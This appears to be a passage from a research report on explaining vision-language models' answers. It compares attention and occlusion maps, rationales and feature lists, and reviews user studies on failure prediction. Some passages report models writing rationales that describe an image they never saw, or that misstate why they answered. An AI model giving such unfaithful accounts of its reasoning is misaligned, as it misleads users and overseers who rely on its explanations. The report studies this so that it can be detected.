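The usual rationale, "because the umbrella is green", and the usual feature list, "lawn, umbrella, person", would fit all five rows. Even the faithful salience map is the same in three of them. A faithful rationale distinguishes the causes best, but no current method guarantees that a rationale is faithful.

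### Wrong regions and misrecognised regions

Experiments with altered pictures of familiar things show that both causes occur in VLMs. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count things such as the legs of a five-legged puma or the stripes of a four-striped Adidas logo. The models were right 17% of the time. Removing the background, which is comparable to covering the lawn, raised this to 38%. The background had therefore contributed to many of the mistakes, and a faithful map would have marked it. Most answers were still wrong without the background, so it was not the only cause.

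A model can also answer incorrectly about something that its image encoder represented correctly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of VLMs' image encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time, compared with 2% for the five models on the same task. The two figures come from different models, because nobody outside the companies can inspect the five models' encoders. But they suggest that the later stages of a VLM can override correct visual information. When that happens, a list of features from the encoder might include "five legs" even though the model answered "four". The list would be accurate but would not show why the answer was wrong.

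In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one count, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Sixteen VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones, while people scored above 97% on both. In 77% of their errors on edited pictures, the models gave the usual number for that animal or object.

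An attention map might have given some warning of these errors, because the models attended less to the counted parts when they gave the usual number. Artificially increasing that attention reduced the errors, so the attention affected the answers. But when Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the counted parts, accuracy rose by only 4.3 points.

The models gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of pictures with a part added. A salience map can't mark a leg that isn't there, and a detector's list includes only what the detector found. A rationale such as "because dogs have four legs" could at least show that the model had relied on general knowledge.

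### Language priors

A model could easily score well on the first VQA dataset without using the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the dataset's questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%. The people who wrote the questions were looking at the picture, so they tended to ask about things in it.

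The second version of the dataset was an attempt to weaken these priors. For each question, a worker saw the 24 images most similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, for example when they needed a banana that wasn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the most common answer for the new image was the same as for the original.

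Models trained on the old data did worse on the new pairs. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge fell from 60.4% to 54.2%. A model that received only the question fell by a similar amount, from 48.2% to 41.4%, so the models that used images had probably gained about as much from these priors as the question-only model had. The balancing left some priors in place, since a question-only model trained on the new data still scored 43.0%.

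In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the data to make the priors misleading. If "white" answered "What color is the…" questions in training, it did not answer them in the test. The same challenge winner scored 36.3% on this arrangement and 59.7% on the ordinary second version. The drop shows that priors could often override the image. But the design also penalises a model that uses the image and falls back on the prior only when the image is unclear, so it doesn't measure how often priors decide answers on ordinary data.

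These results are now history, since they concern discriminative models from before 2018. But the standard way of training VLMs can still reward a model that ignores the image. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, show that the best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best possible model overall by exactly

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

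where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and A, Q and V are the answer, question and image. The difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose the answer to questions about a banana's colour is "yellow" 95% of the time and "green" otherwise, and the picture always settles it. With natural logarithms, the difference is 0.20, so a model loses little by never using the picture. If umbrellas came in eight equally common colours, the difference would be 2.08, and ignoring the picture would be costly.

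Tests that remove the image from current VLMs have produced very different results. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, though this ratio includes any lucky guesses. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six smaller open models on questions from a mix of benchmarks. They scored 40% to 69% with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

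The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Ahmed and colleagues compared ten kinds of material, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, and found that adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. A VLM that relies on the image for one kind of question may therefore not do so for another.

Rationales are a poor guide to whether the model used an image. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images, the models often described an image that would have justified their answer and didn't mention the clue in the question that had led them to that answer. These descriptions looked the same as those the models wrote when they had an image.

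Replacing the image with a blank tests for a language prior, but it misses priors that the picture triggers. In the counting experiments, changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot in the picture and then given the usual number. A finer test changes the image's internal representation while the model is answering. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, found that making this change before a VLM stated an attribute shifted its answer towards the substituted content. This is direct evidence that those answers depended on the image.

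### Misread questions

A map of the image can't show which words of the question mattered, but the same methods can be applied to words. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) used integrated gradients to study a model that chose from 3,000 answers and scored 61.1% on the first VQA dataset. The blank input was an empty question with the image unchanged. Words such as "what", "how" and "there" often had the most influence on the answer, while nouns often had very little.

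One visual question answering model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were. The answer depended on a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", and the model gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were.

Mudrakarta and colleagues then used these measurements to construct failures:

- **Deleting words.** When they deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, the model kept more than half of its original accuracy. It kept 44.3% with no question at all, however, so the single word added less than the first figure suggests.
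- **Replacing the subject.** They replaced the subject of each question with a noun such as "tweet" or "childhood". Of the answers that had been correct, 75.6% stayed the same. They had chosen nouns that consistently had little influence, so ordinary replacements might have changed more answers.
- **Adding a phrase.** Putting "in not a lot of words", "in not many words" or "what is the answer to" before the question lowered accuracy to between 31.7% and 35.5%. Only 19% of answers were correct with all three phrases. With three phrases made of less influential words, such as "tell me", the figure was 46.9%.

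The difference between 19% and 46.9% is good evidence that the measurements were faithful, because adding words measured as influential did far more damage.

Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that the model used generic words to work out the type of answer, and then used the image to choose among a few answers of that type. Such a model would make the umbrella mistake, because it would infer from "colour" that the answer was a colour and then pick the colour of the lawn. A faithful map of the image would mark only the lawn, which would misleadingly suggest that the model had looked for the umbrella in the wrong place. A map of the question would show "colour" bright and "umbrella" dark, revealing that the model had ignored the word "umbrella".

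Another solution is to build a model that works in separate steps. Agrawal and colleagues designed one that predicts the kind of answer needed from the question and separately lists the concepts it recognises in the relevant region of the picture, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". If such a model gave a wrong colour, these outputs could help a user tell whether the error arose in processing the question or the picture.

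The visual part of the 2018 study covered a single network that is now obsolete, but newer models can also miss a word that changes the question. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested three small VLMs on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right 82% to 84% of the time, almost as often as with normal colours. When asked what colour most strawberries are, they should still have answered "red", but their accuracy on such questions fell from 84% to 87% with ordinary pictures to 38% to 47% with recoloured ones. The picture overrode the general knowledge that the question asked for, whereas in the counting experiments general knowledge overrode the picture.

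### Right answers from accidental cues

An accidental cue is the hardest cause to notice because the user has no mistake to investigate. Sonnet 5 answered 96.9% of the questions about ordinary pictures in *CounterCount* correctly, but only 47.5% of those about edited ones. A model can answer "four" for an ordinary dog by counting its legs or by recognising a dog. Either way, the usual explanations would be a map that is bright over the dog and a rationale that it has four legs.

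To tell these apart, an experimenter has to make the cue conflict with the correct answer, as the edited pictures do. Suppose a model answers "green" when asked the color of a green umbrella on a green lawn. If the experimenter turns the lawn brown, the correct answer is still "green", so any other answer would show that the lawn had affected the model's answer.

### All three explanations for the red umbrella

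In the original example, the umbrella is red and the model answers "green". A user who asked for every format might receive the following:

| Explanation | What the user sees | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention map | Umbrella brightest (0.61), then lawn (0.22) | Most of the blended image vector came from the umbrella's region |
| Occlusion map | Lawn brightest (0.35), umbrella faint (0.05) | The answer depended on the lawn |
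| Rationale | "Because the umbrella is green" | Nothing certain about the cause |
| Feature-name list | "lawn, umbrella, person" | A detector found these things |

A user who saw only the attention map and the rationale would probably conclude that the model found the umbrella and misjudged its colour. The occlusion map makes this less likely, because covering the umbrella hardly changed the score. It also rules out a pure language prior, because covering the lawn changed the answer.

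The list adds nothing that the user couldn't see in the photograph, and several causes of the error are still possible. The model may have mistaken a patch of grass for the umbrella, blended the umbrella's colour with its surroundings, or ignored the word "umbrella" and named the main colour in the picture. Covering the lawn can't distinguish between these causes because it removes the source of "green" in all three cases. The table shows other changes that can, with the answers to expect if each cause acted alone.

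| Change | Took grass for the umbrella | Blended the colours | Ignored "umbrella" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the lawn brown | "brown" | "green" becomes less likely, "red" or "brown" more likely | "brown" |
| Enlarge the umbrella, but keep the lawn larger | Probably still "green" | "red" becomes more likely | "green" |
| Ask for the colour of the person's blue coat | "blue" | "blue", or a mixture with green | "green" |

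The model might also have recognised a park and answered with a colour common in parks. Placing the umbrella on a green carpet indoors would test this, because it would remove the park while keeping the green. Real results would be less clear than those in the table, since causes can combine and an edited photograph may be unlike those the model was trained on. An experimenter should therefore record the scores as well as the answers and repeat the tests on several photographs.

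### Turning maps into sentences

Developers can also convert one format into another, for example by describing a salience map in words. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Saliency Map Verbalization* for classifiers of film reviews and news articles, where the map marks words instead of image regions. They judge a description by whether it matches the map, but even an accurate description is an unfaithful explanation if the map does not match the model.

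They also measure how much of the map a description covers by dividing the importance of the items it mentions by the total importance. If the occlusion map gives the lawn 0.35, the umbrella 0.05 and everything else zero, a sentence that mentions only the lawn covers 87.5% of the map (0.35/0.40), and one that mentions only the umbrella covers 12.5%.

Feldhus and colleagues compared template-based descriptions of salience maps with descriptions written by GPT-3.5. The templates matched the map by design but were repetitive. GPT-3.5 added context that readers liked, but it also made errors. It presented some of the least important words as important, and in one case changed "good premise" to "bad premise". For film reviews, ten participants rated its descriptions 5.8 out of 7 for helpfulness, compared with 4.5 for the templates and 4.7 for the original maps. Its descriptions also helped participants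 guess the classifier's output for reviews, but for news articles participants did slightly worse with them than with the templates or the maps. The higher ratings therefore don't show that the descriptions were more accurate.

Describing a map of an image is harder because the map contains no words to quote. Tursun, Denman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models*, did this for image classifiers in four steps:

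1. Keep the brightest parts of the map and draw a box around each connected area.
2. Have CLIP, a model that matches images with text, choose a name for the contents of each box from the object labels of the COCO dataset.
3. Record the box's position and size, its most important parts, and the main colours of the highlighted pixels.
4. Insert these details into a template.

The names and colours make the map easier to discuss, but they come from outside the model being explained. In one picture, the system labelled one of two identical objects "kite" and the other "bird".

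The umbrella photograph shows how a faithful map could lead to a misleading caption. The occlusion map is brightest over the lawn, but a box around the lawn also contains the umbrella. COCO's 80 object labels include "umbrella" but not "grass", so CLIP would probably choose "umbrella". Because the highlighted pixels are mostly green, the caption would then describe a mainly green umbrella, which would seem to confirm the model's mistake.

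A language model given captions of salience maps may not notice when they contradict the classifier's outputs. Tursun and colleagues gave ChatGPT captions for two maps of a picture with a cat and a dog. The caption for the classifier's "tiger cat" output described a dog, and the one for its "bull mastiff" output described a cat. ChatGPT repeated both descriptions and concluded that the classifier could probably tell cats from dogs. The study presents only individual examples, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

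### Linking sentences to regions

Some explanations link words in a rationale to parts of the image, as in Wu and Mooney's colour-matched nouns, so a user can notice when "umbrella" points to the grass. A link based on the features that the rationale generator used shows where the word came from, but the answer may have come from something else. If a separate network finds the named object in the photograph, it will link "umbrella" to the umbrella regardless of what the model used to answer. The explanation would then look well supported because the sentence and the picture agree, even if the model based its answer on the grass.

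### When two formats disagree

Conflicting explanations can confuse users, but both may be correct. The attention and occlusion maps differ because they measure different things. The rationale "because the umbrella is green" and the occlusion map could also both be faithful, if the surrounding grass caused the model to register the umbrella as green. Users can't tell from the disagreement whether that happened or the model invented the rationale. If the occlusion map is sound, though, the model didn't judge the umbrella's colour from the umbrella alone, so a sensible next test is to change the grass.

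Agreement between formats can also mislead, because one format may repeat evidence from the other. A caption made from a salience map will identify the same region as the map, and a rationale chosen with the help of attention weights will tend to mention whatever the attention map highlights. Agreement would be stronger evidence if covering the lawn and removing an internal "grass" feature both lowered the score for "green", because each test changes a different part of the process.

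## Whether explanations help people predict the model or complete a task

A user of the umbrella model will rarely have time to recolour lawns and rerun the model, so an explanation is useful to them if it helps them decide whether to accept an answer. Researchers often measure this with failure prediction, a test in which a person guesses whether the model will answer, or has answered, correctly. To do well, the person needs a good mental model, which is a working picture of what the system can do and when it fails. Someone who has noticed that the model tends to name the main colour of a scene could predict that it will answer "green" for a red umbrella on a lawn, without seeing any explanation.

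Whether an explanation helps people is separate from whether it is faithful to the model. A faithful salience map may not help anyone because it is too hard to read, and an unfaithful rationale can still help if it tends to sound odd when the model is wrong.

### Watching the model and seeing inside it

Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2018) gave each of 280 crowdworkers one of two tasks. In failure prediction, the worker saw an image and a question and guessed whether the model would answer correctly. In the other, harder task, the worker predicted the model's exact answer. Each worker dealt with a single question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", across 100 images, using the first 50 for practice and the last 50 for the test. Some workers received feedback after each practice guess, but nobody received any during the test.

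| Task | Without feedback | With feedback | Simple strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the model is right | 62.66% | 75.75% | 58.29% (always guess "right") |
| Predict the exact answer | 21.27% | 51.11% | 31.43% (give the model's most common answer to that question) |

Fifty examples therefore raised failure prediction by 13.09 percentage points and more than doubled exact-answer prediction. Some of the gain in exact-answer prediction came from learning which answers the model uses. The model tends to answer "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" instead of a clock time, which nobody could know in advance. But workers with feedback also did much better than the simple strategy, so they must have learned to connect features of the pictures with particular answers. The pictures in this task were random, so workers often had to predict the model's answer about something that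 wasn't in the picture, such as the colour of an umbrella.

Other workers also saw one of three explanations: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers (without the answers themselves), attention maps over the image and the words of the question, or Grad-CAM maps for the top answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested the explanations with feedback, without feedback, and during practice only. None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference to either task.

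The confidence bars may have contained little useful information. A simple rule that predicted failure from the model's confidence in its top answer was right 60% of the time, barely better than always guessing that the model was right. The Grad-CAM maps did contain useful information. A small network that received the question and the map predicted failures with 73.14% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that received the question and ordinary image features. These networks were trained on two-thirds of a large dataset, far more examples than any worker saw, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against comparing them with people. Still, a map can contain information about failure that people don't extract. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

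The study could have missed a small benefit because it had few workers per question. If its 280 workers were divided evenly across two tasks and seven questions, each combination had 20 workers to cover all the conditions.

### Predicting failures on varied questions

A larger set of explanations did help in a later experiment. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, divided 90 participants into six groups of 15 and collected 10,513 predictions. The model chose from 3,000 answers. A control group saw only the image and the question. The other groups saw one of the following:

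- an attention map
- an attention map that they could redraw
- a map of attention over objects
- a "semantic" set of labelled boxes, relations between objects, and a sentence
- all the formats together

After each prediction, participants in every group saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities. The groups that received explanations alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without.

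Explanations improved people's predictions of the model overall (p = 0.0001). The improvement was significant when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001) but not when it was right (p = 0.061). Better predictions are more useful when the model is wrong, since users gain most from spotting mistakes.

A user can also spot more mistakes by becoming more suspicious. Suppose a model is wrong on 60 of 100 questions, and a user who guesses at random starts to predict failure 70% of the time instead of 50%. The user's accuracy rises from 50% to 70% on the wrong answers and falls to 30% on the right ones. Overall accuracy rises to 54%, although the user has learned nothing about which answers are wrong. The significance tests alone don't rule this out. They also treat every prediction as independent, although each participant made dozens or hundreds of them, so the reported p-values are probably too small.

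The group that saw every format did no better than the others. In interviews afterwards, some participants said the amount of information was overwhelming, and some were confused when the formats conflicted. Having less practice may also have held this group back. Each session lasted an hour and reading explanations takes time, so its members completed about 56 trials each, compared with about 275 in the control group. The control group's extra practice makes the other groups' gains more impressive, but the "all formats" group had the least chance to learn from feedback.

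Alipour and colleagues also asked participants to rate each explanation before making their prediction. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the model was right and worse predictions when it was wrong. This pattern would arise if people rate an explanation by how convincing it is and then trust the model accordingly.

### Rationales that give away the answer

Park and colleagues tested whether explanations from their PJ-X system helped people judge if the model had answered correctly. People saw the image, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer. The model was right in half of the cases. The researchers ran the same test on the task of naming the activity in a picture.

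| System that supplied the explanation | Accuracy, visual question answering | Accuracy, naming activities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Trained on reasons, text only | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Trained on image descriptions instead of reasons | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Full system, with a reason and a map | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The full system did best on both tasks, but Park and colleagues give neither the number of participants nor a significance test. The comparison with the text-only system doesn't isolate the benefit of the map, because removing attention from the generator also made its sentences worse.

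A more serious limitation is that the explanation can reveal the model's hidden answer. In the umbrella example, a person who saw the photograph, the correct answer "red" and the rationale "because the umbrella is green" could infer that the model had wrongly answered "green", without learning anything about why. An unfaithful rationale would allow the same inference. In ordinary use, the user sees the model's answer but doesn't know the correct one. The 12.5-point gain is therefore weak evidence that the same explanations would help a user decide when to trust the model.

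### Guessing a secret image

Ray and colleagues measured how explanations affect people's performance on a task they share with the model, instead of how well people predict its answers. In their game, the system picks one of several similar images. The player asks questions about it, the VQA model answers, and the player guesses which image it is. The model makes mistakes, so the player has to judge which answers to believe.

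In the controlled version, 69 crowdworkers played 1,469 games with five images each. Players started with ten points and lost one for every question. They played in sessions of five games. One group never saw explanations. The others alternated between sessions without and with explanations, and each player saw either attention maps, answers to related questions, or both. For the related questions, the system picked five questions similar to the player's and showed the model's answers for each image.

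| Explanation | Games won with it | Games won by the same group without it | Gain over all groups' first sessions (61.15%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 66.67% | 64.92% | 5.52 points | 0.1 |
| Answers to related questions | 71.48% | 64.54% | 10.33 points | 0.0019 |
| Both | 69.03% | 63.25% | 7.88 points | 0.03 |

Answers to related questions helped players, but attention maps had no significant effect. The headline gain of 10.33 points comes from a favorable comparison between one group's sessions with explanations and everyone's first sessions, when they were new to the game. Compared with the same group's games without explanations, the gain was 6.94 points for related answers and 1.75 for attention maps. Practice probably explains little of the difference, because players who never saw explanations did not improve reliably from session to session.

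Unlike the three formats in this report, related answers are further examples of what the model does. In one game, the model's answer suggested a toilet, and one picture showed a prominent toilet. The related answers showed that the model also detected a toilet in a second picture, probably because it had mistaken a sink or a bathtub for one. The player asked whether there was a sink, then correctly picked the second picture. As with the feedback that helped Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers, the player learned from the model's behaviour without seeing its internal states.

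Ray and colleagues had three other workers rate how correct each explanation was. Players who received incorrect explanations won less often than players without any, perhaps because a bad explanation led them to reject a correct answer. Correct explanations didn't raise the win rate in general, but they did in games where most of the model's answers were wrong and at least one explanation was good (p = 0.013). Ray and colleagues suggest that players in those games noticed the doubtful answers and asked follow-up questions. But they didn't assign good and bad explanations to players at random, so a good explanation may also be a sign that the model had processed that picture well.

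The difference was larger when players could choose whether to see explanations, but the evidence that explanations caused it is weaker. About 60 people in six teams played 206 games for prize money, with 20 images per game. They could see explanations by giving up an extra two points per question. Players won 47% of the 157 games in which they used explanations at least once and 28% of the 49 in which they never did (p = 0.019). They used explanations in 61.2% of games in the first half of the competition and 91.3% in the second.

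Players increasingly chose to buy explanations despite the price, which suggests that they valued them. This trend also undermines the comparison of win rates, because most of the games without explanations came early, when players had less practice. Teams that bought explanations may also have played more carefully anyway. The voluntary and controlled results aren't directly comparable, since Ray and colleagues used a different VQA network for each, and only the one in the controlled games received features of detected objects.

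### Ranking the model's abilities

People can also use explanations to form a general view of a model's strengths. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) had participants rank four types of question by how well a model handled them. A user could rank the types correctly and still overrate the model on every one, so this task differs from judging a model's overall capability, the subject of *The Illusion of Competence*.

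The study compared two models. SVQA resembled the model in the failure-prediction experiment, while SOBERT used a small transformer and also received features of detected objects. Each model had a control group and an explanation group of ten people. Every participant completed 25 blocks of four trials, with one question each about an action, an attribute, an object and a count. All participants saw the model's top five answers with their probabilities. The explanation groups saw an attention map first. After each block, participants ranked the four trials, and the researchers correlated these rankings with the model's true order of accuracy.

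| Model | Final correlation, control group | Final correlation, with attention maps | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVQA | 0.757 | 0.805 | 0.07 |
| SOBERT | 0.611 | 0.921 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Alipour and colleagues describe the improvement as significant for both models, but the p-value of 0.07 for SVQA is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also fitted learning curves to the rankings, and for both models the steepest part of the curve was steeper with maps.

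The gain for SOBERT is large partly because its control group did poorly. If that group had ranked as well as the SVQA control group, the gain would have been 0.16 instead of 0.31. Each group had only ten people, so a few unusually good or bad participants could have produced the difference between the two control groups.

It's also unclear what the participants learned from the maps. SOBERT answered 88.35% of action questions and 86.63% of attribute questions correctly. The difference is less than half an answer in 25 trials, so participants could not have learned to rank actions above attributes by counting mistakes. Both models had the same order, with actions first and counting last, and many people would guess that counting is hard. The maps may have reinforced such guesses by looking neat for a single action and scattered for a group of objects. Participants would then have ranked the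 questions correctly without knowing much about either model.

### Why the results differ

The studies gave people different information at the moment of judgement and different chances to learn.

| Study | What people had when they judged | Feedback | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Image, question, and a map or confidence bars | During practice, for some groups | One question per person, across 100 images |
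| Alipour and colleagues, failure prediction | Image, question and explanation | After every trial | Varied, with no yes/no or counting questions |
| Park and colleagues | Image, question, correct answer and explanation | None mentioned | Chosen because people can give reasons for the answers |
| Ray and colleagues, controlled games | Five images, the model's answer and explanations | The result of the game | The players' own |
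| Alipour and colleagues, ranking | Image, question, map and the model's top five answers | The model's answers in every trial | Equal numbers of four types |

Feedback and the choice of questions probably combined to affect how much the maps helped. A worker who sees 50 answers to "What color is the umbrella?" can learn directly that the model names the main colour, so a map adds little. When every trial brings a different question, past answers are less useful for predicting the next one, and an explanation of the current case can help more. Feedback can't fully explain why maps didn't help, because they didn't help Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers without feedback either. But those workers never found out what the model had answered, so they couldn't learn whether a map that highlighted the lawn usually meant a mistake.

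Salience maps also can't explain an answer that doesn't depend on the image. The model in that study usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture. A worker can learn this from a few examples, but a map would not reveal it. Alipour and colleagues excluded all yes/no questions, which removed many such cases, as well as counting questions, so their result applies to a narrower range of questions than people ask in practice.

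Users can check more when they see an explanation together with the model's answer. Suppose the question is what color an umbrella is, and the attention map highlights the lawn. Before the answer appears, the map shows only that the model attended to an odd place. If the user also sees the answer "green", the map suggests that the model reported the color of the lawn. People in the failure-prediction studies couldn't make this comparison because they had to make their predictions before seeing the answer. People in the controlled games could, but attention maps still had no significant effect, so seeing the map and answer together may be necessary for a map to help but isn't sufficient.

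The explanations also came from different sources. In the failure-prediction study by Alipour and colleagues, human annotators had supplied the labels, boxes, relations and sentences of the semantic set, and the model's attention map only selected which of them to show. The object-attention map came from a second image encoder used for explanations, while the original encoder still supplied the answers. Such a map could highlight the umbrella even if the answering model had detected nothing there.

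These explanations may still have helped people predict failures. A list of boxes on a crowded picture could alert a user that the question was difficult, and a sentence about the wrong object could reveal that the model's attention was misplaced. But better predictions don't show that participants understood how the answering model worked.

### Attribute names on their own

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a feature-name list. Ray and colleagues used their list of objects and scenes only in the voluntary games, where players who bought explanations received every format at once. Alipour and colleagues combined labels with boxes, relations and sentences.

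The list in the voluntary games also had an advantage unrelated to explanation, because it described only the secret image. A player who read "lawn, umbrella, person" could look for a picture with an umbrella, even if the list didn't show how the model had reached its answer. Any help from the list would therefore come partly from these extra clues.

The nearest test of names alone concerns models that score how well two images match. Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, developed a method called SANE, which explains a match with a salience map and one attribute, such as "golden" or "striped". The map comes from covering random parts of one image and measuring how the match score changes. SANE then ranks the attributes by a weighted sum of three quantities:

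e = φ₁ â + φ₂ cos(m, n) + φ₃ T

Here â is the detector's confidence that the attribute is present, cos(m, n) is the similarity between the salience map m and a map n of where the attribute appears, and T measures how often the attribute raises the model's scores in general. A plain detector would rank by â alone. The other two terms favour attributes connected with the match, so the comparison helps show whether names should reflect the model's behaviour as well as the picture's contents.

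Plummer and colleagues showed 59 people sets of three images, A, B and C, and asked whether the model rated B or C as the better match for A. The images came from two datasets, one of clothes that people had combined into outfits and one of animals. Each person answered ten questions in one of seven versions of the test. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Explanation | Correct, clothes | Found it helpful, clothes | Correct, animals | Found it helpful, animals |
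|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random maps | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Salience maps | 56.7% | 100.0% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Most likely attribute | 62.5% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 69.2% |
| SANE attribute | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| Random maps and SANE attribute | 65.8% | 75.0% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| Salience maps and SANE attribute | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

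The attribute SANE chose did better than the detector's most likely attribute on both datasets, by 6.4 and 8.2 points. It also did better than salience maps alone. These differences suggest that names tied to the model's behaviour help more than names of whatever is in the picture.

This evidence is weak, however. Each question in each version received between one and four answers, so with 50 questions, every percentage has a standard error of at least three points. The random maps contain no information, but people who saw them scored eight points higher on animals than people who saw nothing, which gives a sense of the noise. The control group's 42.0% is below chance, which inflates the apparent gains on animals. Adding real maps to the attribute lowered the score on animals from 61.3% to 52.5% but raised it slightly on clothes.

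Everyone who saw salience maps of clothes rated them helpful, although their predictions were 9.3 points worse than those of people with no explanation. The groups were small, but this result is a reason not to judge maps by whether users say they help.

SANE also shows one attribute at a time, so the study doesn't test whether people can use a list. The concept lists that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested were longer, but their system calculated the model's output from the concepts participants marked. Neither experiment shows how well a person would predict a VQA model's answer from a list such as "lawn, umbrella, person".

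### Tests with vision-language models

Some recent work on VLMs still evaluates explanations by asking people to rate them. In the user study for *Saliency-R1* (2026), a method that trains VLMs to produce better salience maps, 12 volunteers rated maps for ten questions. The average rating rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. The volunteers found the new maps more convincing, but they didn't have to predict anything. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) uses more demanding tests, in which participants judge whether predictions are correct and try to answer the questions from the explanations alone.

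He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied people who had to judge a VLM's answer without seeing the image, as a blind user might. Overreliance, or accepting a wrong answer, is a particular danger here because the user can't check the rationale against the image. The researchers therefore added two scores to the rationale.

Visual fidelity is the share of the rationale's claims about the picture that a second VLM confirms. Contrastiveness measures whether the rationale supports the chosen answer more than the alternatives. A language model first hides any mention of the possible answers in the rationale. Another model then estimates the probability that the remaining text implies each answer, and the score is

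C = P(chosen answer) / Σ P(each possible answer)

In one example, a VLM answered "noon" when asked the time of day in a photograph taken in the afternoon. Its rationale mentioned a clock but not the time it showed. The rationale implied "noon" with probability 0.98 and "afternoon" with probability 0.72, which gives a contrastiveness of about 0.57. Visual fidelity was 0.50, so the product of the two scores was about 0.29. Users could take this low score as a warning that the rationale may be unreliable, even though it is fluent.

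Showing participants this product raised their accuracy at judging answers by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The gain came from a second model with access to the image, so it doesn't show that participants understood why the first model gave its answers. If a VLM wrote "because the umbrella is green" about a photograph of a red umbrella, the second model could detect the error. The user would avoid the mistake without learning about the lawn. Rationales have an advantage over maps for this purpose because they contain claims that another system can check.

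The scores were least dependable as a warning of wrong answers on questions from blind users, who need that warning most. He and colleagues compared the average product for correct and incorrect answers across three VLMs and three datasets. On questions about everyday photographs, it was 0.27 to 0.32 higher for correct answers. On VizWiz, whose questions come from blind users, it was 0.17 higher for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.08 higher for Qwen2.5-VL. For GPT-4o, it was 0.08 lower for correct answers, though this difference was not significant.

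## How users read each format and when it misleads them

Users deciding whether to trust an answer are likely to draw a different inference from each explanation format. If a salience map is bright over an umbrella, they may be tempted to conclude that the model found the right object and so got the colour right. A fluent rationale can make the model look competent, because a person would have to see and understand the picture to write the same sentence. If a feature-name list contains "umbrella", users may assume that the umbrella affected the answer.

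The value of any such cue depends on how often it accompanies right and wrong answers. Let p be the model's accuracy, r the share of its right answers that come with the cue, and w the share of its wrong answers that do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer with the cue is right is

P(right | cue) = p r / (p r + (1 − p) w)

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and its salience map highlights the relevant object for 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A user who sees the object highlighted should be 71% confident that the answer is right (0.48/0.68). If the map also highlights the object for 80% of wrong answers, the user's confidence should stay at 60%, however sensible the map looks. Users can't tell from a single example which case applies.

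### Maps on the right object

Attention maps often point to relevant regions even when the answer is wrong, and Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) report in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* that this misleads users. For example, the attention map for the umbrella photograph puts 0.61 of its weight on the umbrella, but the model still wrongly answers "green".

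One remedy for misleading salience maps is a second map, called an error map, which marks the regions where the model is prone to err. XAITK's *Generating Error Maps and Evaluating Attention and Error Maps*, a documentation page from an explainable-AI toolkit, outlines the method. Developers train a second network to predict whether the VQA model will answer correctly, then apply Grad-CAM to that network to find the regions behind its prediction.

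Suppose the second network has learned that the VQA model often fails on small objects that differ in colour from their surroundings. The error map for the umbrella photograph would then be bright over the umbrella, as the attention map is. From the two maps together, a user could learn that the model attended to the right object but tends to get objects like it wrong.

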